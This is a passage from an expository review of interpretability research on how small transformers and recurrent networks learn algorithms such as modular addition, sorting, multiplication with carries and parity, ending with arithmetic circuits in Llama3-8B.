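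Many networks learned neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums had clearly circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may use a noisy version of a known algorithm.

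### One algorithm or two

The early studies left a gap in the middle of the network. They described what went into the MLP and what came out, but confirmed the step between by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle, set by its phase φ, and its output weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

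∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the network adds the rectangles to estimate the area. In the trained network, the sum was within 3 to 5 percent of the true integral. Yip and colleagues also used the weights alone to prove a limit on the error, but that limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 percent.

They then found something odd. The Clock formula fit the logits of these Pizza networks better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 percent of the variation against 86 percent. The reason was a second, weaker wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

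−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

If a and b are opposite, w(a−b) is half a turn and −cos(w(a−b)) equals 1. The extra term therefore supports the right answer most strongly where the main signal disappears. For 12 + 2 on the circle with k = 3, the main factor is 0.03 and the extra term's factor is 0.999. Zhong and colleagues had seen these extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, the extra circles bring the output close to that of a Clock, even though the networks still average their inputs.

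McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 14 meets both conditions.

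Sets like these are called cosets. The numbers modulo a prime such as 59 or 113 don't divide into smaller cosets, but the networks use what McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. A neuron of a given frequency is active on a set of numbers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle. Neurons of other frequencies are active on other sets, and the right answer is the number these sets have in common. Renumbering so that every neuron has frequency 1 made neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs look alike.

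The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs, assuming each neuron is a pure wave. For a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score, and for a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

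Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on what we want to predict. We can use the shared account to predict how many circles a network will have, but not which sums will fail when we delete some of them, because a single Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers and a single Clock circle does not.

### Multiplication and shuffles

Networks trained on modular multiplication multiply by adding exponents on a circle, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3, and 3⁵ gives 5, which is the remainder of 12 divided by 7. The method at first seemed less orderly because analyses found nearly every frequency at once, but the paper attributes this disorder to the use of waves suited to addition. If researchers order the numbers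 by exponent, a few clean frequencies appear.

Both tasks involve groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third, where each element has an inverse that undoes it. The ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since doing one shuffle after another gives a third shuffle. The order of the shuffles matters, so a circle can't represent the whole group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all groups, in which the network represents each element as a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. They applied this account to modular addition and shuffles.

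Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits built on cosets instead. One coset in the five-card group contains all the shuffles that move the first card to position 4. If one shuffle moves the first card to position 2, and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, their combination is in this coset. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers, and similar facts about the other cards narrow them down to one without any matrix multiplication.

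McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for every group. It doesn't affect the evidence for rotations in modular addition, which rests on separate ablations. They also suggest that both tasks might have a shared explanation. An exact coset is a special case of an approximate one, so networks might learn to intersect approximate cosets for any group. Their proof covers only modular addition, and they present the extension to other groups as a conjecture to test.

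### Finding the second-largest number

The transformer that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but a few waves describe most of what they do. Much smaller networks are still hard to explain when their tasks lack such regularity. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of these smaller networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each.

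ARC has spent most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They have no bias terms, and their state starts at zero:

new state = ReLU(W_hh × old state + W_hi × next number)
logits = W_oh × final state

ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It has analysed three of these networks and used what it learned from each to design a better one by hand.

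| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

The smallest network only has to find the lower of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The hand-built version does this exactly, with these weights:

- W_hi: +1 into neuron 1 and −1 into neuron 2
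- W_hh: −1 from each neuron to itself and +1 to the other
- W_oh: +1 from neuron 1 and −1 from neuron 2 to the first position's logit, with the signs reversed for the second position

Suppose the numbers are 0.5 and 2. After the first number, neuron 1 has the value 0.5 and neuron 2 has the value 0. At the second number, neuron 1's input is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and neuron 2's input is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so its value becomes 0. The logits are 1.5 for the first position and −1.5 for the second, so the network correctly selects 0.5. In general, for inputs x₀ and x₁, the first logit is x₁ − x₀ and the second is x₀ − x₁.

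Once ARC had rescaled the trained network's neurons, its weights had the same signs as these but different sizes. The sizes hardly matter when only one neuron is active at the end, because the answer is then always right. Both are active only in two wedges around the line x₀ = x₁. There the difference between the second logit and the first is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. The network picks the second position if Δ is positive, so its decision boundary is the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. This is the correct boundary only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and in the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048. If a₀ is the larger, then for the numbers 1 and 1.0003 the network picks the second position, although the second number is higher.

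The error rate follows from the geometry. A line whose slope is off by 1/2,048 makes an angle of half that, in radians, with the correct line. The lines separate on both sides of the origin, so the network errs over a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A point whose coordinates are two independent numbers from a bell curve is equally likely to lie in any direction. A full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

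The trained network has every step of the exact procedure, but it is partial by the definitions used here because it lacks precision. It handles large inputs well, because multiplying both numbers by a thousand leaves the answer unchanged. But it gets roughly half of the pairs that differ by less than one part in 2,048 wrong, so its error rate on a dataset of near-ties would be far higher than 1 in 13,000.

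### When an explanation is complete

ARC calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its structure, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like a tested sample. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For a network that chooses between ten positions, someone who has not looked at the weights could give a mechanistic estimate of 10 percent.

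One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, a few operations give the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to be that precise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network.

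The stricter test is surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the lucky coincidences that an explanation relies on and whatever it leaves unexplained. A check with even odds that comes out the right way costs one bit. For the smallest network, ARC counts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four regions outside the wedges
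- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. Training plausibly supplied 40 bits of optimization, because it had to tune the two near-equalities. The test excludes explanations that merely list every case. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

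That already rules out a pure case-by-case analysis of the 32-parameter network. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's neurons to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one.

### The 432-parameter network

ARC has a clear account of only 5 of the 16 neurons in the largest of the three. Two of them together keep track of the highest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. For the list 3, 1, 5:

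| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. These gaps are useful for the task because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The hand-built network with 22 neurons computes one such gap for each of the ten positions.

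Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five are also approximate, and it has not worked out how the errors add up. It has no mechanistic estimate of the 95.3 percent that can compete with sampling, and has publicly challenged others to produce one.

Two readers worked on it in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses the highest number so far, the second-highest, and how long ago the highest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these neurons' activity, but closer to 95 percent on some subsets. It left out several other neurons and did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-highest number.

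When Keane, the other reader, set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 percent, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that the network's state moves along a spiral as it processes the list, so that an angle encodes the position, and the output weights convert this angle into logits. A smaller shift in the state depends on which of the two largest numbers comes first. Ablating almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, so a small circuit is unlikely to perform most of the computation.

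Someone replying in the thread asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then tracked which neurons were active at each step. Once that pattern is known, the whole calculation is a product of matrices, which standard linear algebra can analyse. The two orders had quite different dynamics, but the analysis did not produce an estimate of the network's accuracy.

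ARC has made more progress on networks whose weights are random. ARC's overview of its research describes a method for multilayer perceptrons that passes statistics of the inputs from layer to layer and estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. This efficiency guarantee holds on average over random weights. Training gives weights a structure that such a method would miss unless someone supplied it as advice. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

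## Training many networks on the same task

Analyzing one network shows what that network learned, but another trained from different starting weights may have learned something else. Researchers therefore train many networks on the same task and change one thing between runs, such as the starting weights, the training data or the architecture. They then group the networks by mechanism and test them all on inputs unlike those in training. If networks with one mechanism fail on these inputs and networks with another do not, the mechanism is a good candidate for the cause, because little else differs between the groups. Zhong and colleagues used this design when they varied the attention in their Clock and Pizza networks. Networks can also learn different mechanisms when the data and architecture stay the same.

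### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The network reads the list, then writes the numbers from lowest to highest, so at each step it has to find the next number above the one it just wrote. A single attention layer can do this, so the second is not needed. Each layer had one attention head, the networks received no information about position, and only the starting weights differed between runs.

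The networks that learned the task sorted new lists of 16 perfectly. When the researchers switched off the second attention layer, the networks split into two tight groups. Accuracy stayed perfect in one group, which the researchers call single-stage, and fell to about zero in the other, which they call two-stage. Switching off the first attention layer broke every network.

On longer lists the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks got worse and worse. The reason lies in the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. For K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap is

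(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256, so small gaps are common in long lists. Single-stage networks could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, even one of only 16 numbers. Such runs almost never occur in random training lists, so this fault barely affected the training loss.

A single-stage network spreads its attention over several numbers. If it has just written 40 and the list also contains 43, 52 and 58, its head might give most of its weight to 43 and some to the other two. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers then select the right number from this blend. On lists of the training length, an average of 3.6 numbers received more than 4 percent of the head's attention, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long,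 the first-layer average was 8.7 in single-stage networks and 3.1 in two-stage ones.

In two-stage networks, the layers divide the work by gap size. With the second attention layer turned off, most of these networks failed on whole lists but still got every step with a gap of 1 right. To test the division causally, the researchers forced each head in turn to attend to a wrong number and counted how often the network then wrote that number. Redirecting the second head made the network write the wrong number nearly every time, at all gap sizes. Redirecting the first head, with its input to the second left unchanged, often had this effect at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20.

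At medium gaps the first head also seems to help the second find the correct next number. In normal use the second head put most of its attention on that number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first. To test whether the second head relied on the first, the researchers took 250 as the number just written and forced the first head to attend to various higher numbers. The number the second head attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced target, and it rose with the target, levelling off near 300. This is consistent with the first head supplying an upper limit and the second searching only below it. The pattern did not hold for targets very close to 250, where the first layer alone can usually find the next number.

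The scale of the starting weights affected which mechanism a network learned. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 percent of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. A likely reason is that the layer with larger weights receives larger gradients at first and so learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, training does not make the second layer useful. The task's difficulty also affected the outcome, as nearly all networks were single-stage with 64 possible numbers and most were two-stage with 512.

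Zhou and colleagues' conjecture predicts that transformers will tend to sort inputs longer than those in training, because a short RASP-L program can sort. These results show that the existence of such a program does not determine which procedure a particular run will learn.

Three further experiments limit what we can conclude about depth. Networks with two heads per layer handled long lists even when they were single-stage, and so did one-layer networks with two heads. The weakness therefore comes from having only one attention head, not from single-layer solutions in general. The two-stage networks do not have a complete sorting algorithm either. Every network failed abruptly once a gap between neighbouring numbers was large enough, and training on longer lists, where large gaps are rarer, made networks fail at smaller gaps.

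The last experiment reversed the result. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list that could contain duplicates. Single-stage and two-stage networks appeared again, but here the single-stage ones did better on long lists. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is common in long lists. They were better with duplicates, which are hard for a different reason. If the minimum has attention score a₁ and n copies of the next number each have score a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

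a₁ − a₂ > log n

Twenty copies require a margin of about 3. So neither "simpler generalizes better" nor its opposite holds for both tasks. The outcome depends on whether the inputs a mechanism handles badly become more common in the new conditions.

### Why two-step questions fail and comparisons succeed

Networks that store facts can have a gap similar to the one that a rare kind of number list exposed in the sorting experiments. It appears when a question combines facts that were never combined in training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with questions that chain two facts. With real facts, such a question would be "Barack's wife was born in", where the network has to get from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964 without writing down the intermediate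 step.

The networks learned 5 percent of the facts individually but never saw these reserved facts in a two-step question. After 14,000 training steps, they answered the training questions almost perfectly but got at most 9.2 percent of new questions about the other facts right. With about fifty times as much training, accuracy on these new questions approached 100 percent. Accuracy on questions that chained the reserved facts was still zero after two million steps.

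Activation patching and the logit lens revealed a circuit with two halves:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact and store the intermediate entity, such as Michelle, at the position of the first relation ("wife").
2. Layers 6 to 8 combine that entity with the second relation ("born in") and look up the second fact.

A transformer's lower and upper layers each need their own copy of the facts, because the upper layers cannot use weights stored in the lower ones. The upper layers stored a fact only if some training question used it as a second step. For the reserved facts, the lower layers still found the right intermediate entity, but the upper layers lacked the fact needed for the second step.

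This account also explains the late improvement. A network that memorizes everything has to store about 382,000 items, made up of 40,000 facts and nine training questions for each of the 38,000 unreserved facts. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items, so weight decay favours it in the long run. As this predicts, the improvement came sooner with more weight decay and with more questions per fact. Adding entities without changing the number of questions per fact did not make it come sooner.

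Wang and colleagues tested the storage explanation by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four, so that both halves of the circuit could use the same stored facts. The networks then began to answer questions about the reserved facts, though they learned to do so much more slowly than they learned to answer the ordinary questions. This is good evidence for the explanation, although sharing weights also changes the network in other ways, such as halving the number of separate layers to train.

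In a second task, the networks learned the attributes of 1,000 entities and had to compare them, for example by saying which of two people was older. They again improved late, but this time they could also compare entities whose attributes had been reserved. The lower layers looked up both ages at the same time, each at its own entity's position, and the upper layers compared them. Since both lookups used the same layers, one copy of each fact was enough. Both tasks require two facts and used the same training method, but the networks failed on reserved facts only in the task that needs its facts one after the other.

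### Carries in multiplication

Multiplication also needs its results in order. To find the digit in column k, counting the ones column as 0, we can compute

column sum: s(k) = sum of a(i) × b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k
running total: t(k) = s(k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of t(k) is the answer's digit in column k, and the remaining digits are the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34, the column sums are 8, 10 and 3, starting from the ones column. The 10 in the tens column gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1, which raises the hundreds column to 4, so the answer is 408.

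In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, starting from the ones digit. The networks got about 81 percent of individual digits right but only about 1 percent of whole answers. A twelve-layer network did no better. The networks quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the hundreds digit, but they never learned the four digits in between, which depend on the most products and carries.

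The same small architecture reached 100 percent accuracy when the researchers changed the training text. At first, each example included the partial products and running sums of long multiplication. The researchers removed some of these steps after every pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. By then the network had learned to do the intermediate steps internally.

Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on each output digit's logits. In the successful network, every input digit that should affect a column did, but in the failed network, some of the lower input digits had no effect on the middle columns. A probe could also read the running total t(k) far more accurately from the successful network. The successful network's first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their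 products at various positions, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column.

This suggested a more direct repair. The researchers again trained without any written working, but added a penalty for failing to predict the running total from two of the second layer's heads. Accuracy rose to 99 percent. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, but ordinary training had found a solution that left out the middle columns. The repair is specific to multiplication, though, since someone has to know which intermediate value the network should be trained to compute.

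Researchers disagree about why this value was hard to learn. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dependencies between digits that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from writing the digits in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters that applies one local rule repeatedly is enough.

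Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, kept the digits in a line and made a much smaller change, putting a space between every two digits so that 0123 became "0 1 2 3". Their three six-layer transformers trained with spaces got 89, 80 and 78 percent of four-digit products exactly right, while the only one trained without spaces got 1 percent. The spaces move the digits further apart, so distance alone cannot be the obstacle. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit. Without it, the same vector has to represent one digit and predict another. They have not yet separated this from other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow.

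In the networks that learned the task, the vector at the space before a digit encoded the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. The researchers tested whether a network used this encoding by patching in the vector from another problem with the same column sum but a different carry. If the column sum is 23 and the carry is 10, the total is 33 and the digit is 3. Replacing the carry with 5 should give 28 and change the digit to 8. For the thousands column, patching the vector after the fifth of the six layers produced the digit implied by the new carry in 84 percent of cases.

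A strict bag of heuristics would lack this dependence between columns. Because the column sums were equal, the test doesn't rule out that the patched vector held the total, 28, instead of the carry, 5. In two higher columns, the carry first appeared at a neighbouring digit's space and later reached its own space.

The remaining errors were nearly all in the middle columns and off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. The network also arranges the digits in a circle, so a slightly wrong angle would cause it too. These networks learned the procedure for every column but carry it out imprecisely.

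### Two-digit adders on three-digit sums

Addition has far simpler carries, and a small dataset can contain every rule a network needs. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums use all 200 small rules that make up long addition. The networks still failed on three-digit sums for several reasons, each of which became visible once extra training examples had fixed the one before.

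The first problem was that a one-layer network's rules were tied to positions in the text. The network answered 92 percent of two-digit sums correctly, but less than 0.1 percent of the same sums when they were padded with zeros to three digits, as in 049 + 007. Several position schemes designed for arithmetic did not help, but training on both padded and unpadded sums raised accuracy on the padded ones to 44 percent.

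Next, the network treated the hundreds digit as a carry flag. In sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit is 1 when the tens column carries and 0 otherwise. A network that learned "write 1 if there was a carry" would be right on every training example but wrong on 241 + 320. Extra examples aimed at this confusion reversed the network's preference for the flag digit, but the same amount of ordinary data did not. After training on the targeted examples, the network got the top two digits of the answer right on 69 percent of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none.

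Still, only about 3 percent of answers to those sums were fully correct, because the lower digits were now wrong. Training on the lower digits alone helped somewhat. Training on them together with the correct upper digits helped more, and a larger two-layer network trained this way reached 72 to 75 percent. When that network got the upper digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error at least 95 percent of the time. It tended to be too low when the tens column did not carry and too high when it did. Training on a final set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a thousands digit, from 66 to 82 percent.

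Shintani inferred these stages from outputs, logits and attention, without tracing a full circuit. Every repair added the kind of example that was missing, so the final network did not work out three-digit addition from two-digit sums. But the experiment does show that even with a complete set of local rules, the network still has to learn where each rule applies and that a column's meaning does not depend on the length of the number.

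### Comparing trained networks with compiled ones

In all these studies, researchers had to infer what an ideal network would look like inside. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) instead built one for comparison by compiling algorithms directly into a network's weights, with no training. It used graph attention networks, which work on nodes joined by edges and update every node at once. The compiled networks execute the algorithms exactly, so if a trained network of the same design does worse, the cause must be training rather than a lack of capacity.

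Two of their algorithms visit every node reachable from a starting point. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the start, then all of their neighbours, and so on, which suits a network that updates its nodes together. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before backtracking, so it changes one node at a time and has to keep track of where to return. Networks were easier to train on breadth-first search, even after the researchers controlled for the length and complexity of the worked steps they supplied. They propose that training works best for algorithms that many processors could run in parallel in a few rounds. They call this hypothesis preliminary and name other possible causes, such as the difficulty of storing exact single numbers in dense vectors.

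A third algorithm, Bellman-Ford, finds shortest routes by keeping a running distance for each node. Trained networks did well on this task, although the standard architecture has no natural place to add up distances during the updates. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the networks do part of the calculation in the output layers instead. If so, the networks reach the right answers without following the steps of the algorithm in the training data.

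Kumar and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training for a specific objective tends to split what should be one function into redundant pieces (fracture) and to mix those pieces with unrelated functions, so that behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entanglement). *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which is sympathetic to the idea, points out that tests on ordinary data largely miss such faults, since two networks can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

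Wang and colleagues' two-step circuit looks like a case of fracture, since it stores facts in two places and one of the copies is incomplete. But their comparison networks, trained in the same way, stored each fact in one place, so ordinary training does not always cause fracture. The hypothesis also depends on a judgment about which functions should be one unit. The answer is clear for a fact that a network needs twice, but much less clear for most of what a chatbot does. Redundant pieces also do not always make a network brittle. For example, they did not in a network that learned parity.

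### Networks that learned the complete procedure

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to compute parity. The training data contained strings of at most ten bits, yet the trained networks made no errors on strings of 10,000. The researchers followed how this came about by treating each distinct internal vector as a state of a finite automaton and mapping the transitions between states throughout training.

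At first the network gave almost every training string its own state, in a branching tree that amounts to memorization. Then states began to merge. Suppose two strings require the same outputs whatever bits follow, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Small changes in the internal vector cause small changes in the output, so moving the second string's vector towards the first string's vector improves the second string's output. Training can therefore draw the two vectors together. Once they coincide they stay together, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next bit. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same future outputs.

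When enough states had merged, every transition led back to an existing state, and errors disappeared at all lengths at once. The final automaton had many more states than the two that parity needs. Merging the redundant states by a standard method gave exactly the two-state flip rule, so the network had learned a complete algorithm with a redundant representation.

The hidden states merged only when the network had enough training data and small starting weights. When the researchers varied both, accuracy on 100-bit strings jumped from chance to 100 percent at a sharp boundary, although every network on either side fit its training data. They found similar results for randomly generated automata. They saw no clear merging of hidden states in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, but they did see a similar pattern in its attention.

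Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, obtained perfect generalization from a transformer by building much more into it. Their network applies one layer repeatedly to an expression with full parentheses, such as ((2 + 3) * 4), where the answer is the last digit of the result:

1. Count opening and closing parentheses to find the most deeply nested parts.
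2. Restrict attention to each of these parts separately.
3. Look up the value of each part and write it in place of the part, giving (5 * 4).
4. Repeat until no parentheses remain, which gives 0.

The network was trained on expressions nested one or two levels deep, and learned to count parentheses, route information and work out what each operation returns. It then got every test expression right at depths from 3 to 30, including some more than 40,000 tokens long. This held for arithmetic, true-or-false logic and list operations, using networks with 280 to 4,416 parameters. At least nine out of ten runs succeeded on each task.

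For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary looped transformers, which also reuse one set of weights, on the same expressions:

| Accuracy at nesting depth | 2 (in training) | 3 | 10 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues' network, both tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| Looped transformer, logic | 100% | 55% | 48% | 50% |
| Looped transformer, arithmetic | 100% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

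The looped networks in the table used learned positions. Looped networks with two other position schemes also failed, so reusing weights was not enough. Besides reusing weights, Ito and colleagues forced their network to choose exactly which tokens to work on and to replace each finished part with an exact token. This keeps small errors from building up over thirty rounds. Merged states also prevent this buildup in the parity networks, because two strings in the same state remain exactly alike however many bits follow.

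In the successful cases, the training data also constrain the intermediate results. In the parity task, every prefix of a training string is itself a training string, so the network learns the right output for each intermediate state. The network learns each operation separately from expressions of depth one. In multiplication, the written working and the running totals constrained the intermediate results, but nothing in Wang and colleagues' data required the network to use the reserved facts as second steps.

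The constraint can be indirect. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1. In one version, a cell's next value is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among the cell and its two neighbours. Gray hid the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. Copying the answer from the most similar patterns gives the wrong result, because changing any one cell flips the answer. But the networks predicted four successive time steps, each from their previous prediction, so a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused visible errors in later steps.

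Some networks recovered the missing rule in this way, and in two of them Gray found a computation that matched the odd-or-even rule exactly. The starting weights mattered here too. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data, and the average accuracy of 10.6 percent on the hidden pattern mostly reflects a few networks that learned the rule and many that did not. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns where runs had failed at first. On a rule with wider neighbourhoods, all ten runs succeeded when the networks predicted several steps, and none did when they predicted only one.

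Most of these repairs relied on researchers who already knew the algorithm and could supply its intermediate values, a suitable format or a matching architecture. The parity networks needed the least help, but they were recurrent, and a recurrent network already has the form of an automaton. Ito and colleagues' design does not directly support long addition, where each column depends on the carry from the previous one.

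## Arithmetic inside pre-trained language models

Researchers can help a small network learn arithmetic by choosing its training sums or giving it intermediate results to predict. Language models learn mostly from general text, with much less help of this kind, yet Llama3-8B gets about 97 percent of additions right when both numbers are at most 300. Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether it does this with an algorithm, memorized answers or something in between. They gave the model no extra training on arithmetic and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

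### From a prompt to a circuit

Their running example is "226 − 68 =", which the model correctly completes with 158. To find the components that matter, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, at one position, using its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far this shifted probability from 158 towards 38, the other prompt's answer.

If P is a probability before the patch and P* the probability after it, the effect is

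½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

They averaged this effect over many prompts for each of the four basic operations. The components with large effects suggest how information moves through the network. The first MLP layer processes each number separately, and its neurons respond to properties such as being above 100 or ending in 8. Attention heads then copy information to the position of the "=" sign. Three of these heads are used in all four operations, one each for the first number, the operator and the second number. The MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer at that position. Probing results fit this account, since probes could read the answer accurately only at the "=" sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

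The resulting circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96. Multiplication was the hardest operation to isolate, needing 20 attention heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.90. Six heads were enough for each of the other operations to reach at least 0.96.

### Neurons that recognise a pattern

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the later MLP layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high. The important neurons differed between operations, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

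They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to see which answers its output favoured. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. It therefore gives 158 a small push, but it does the same for 157 and 170. Other neurons follow different kinds of rule:

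- **Remainder:** one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a small number.
- **Digit pattern:** a number has, say, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the ones place.
- **Equal numbers:** both inputs are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0.
- **Several results:** the answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7.

Neurons that respond to only one of the two inputs often don't favour particular answers. Their output seems to provide information to later neurons.

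A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer together. Suppose three neurons are active for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every answer that fits its rule:

| Rule for the result | 158 | 155 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

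Only 158 fits all three rules. In the real model many more neurons contribute, and with different strengths.

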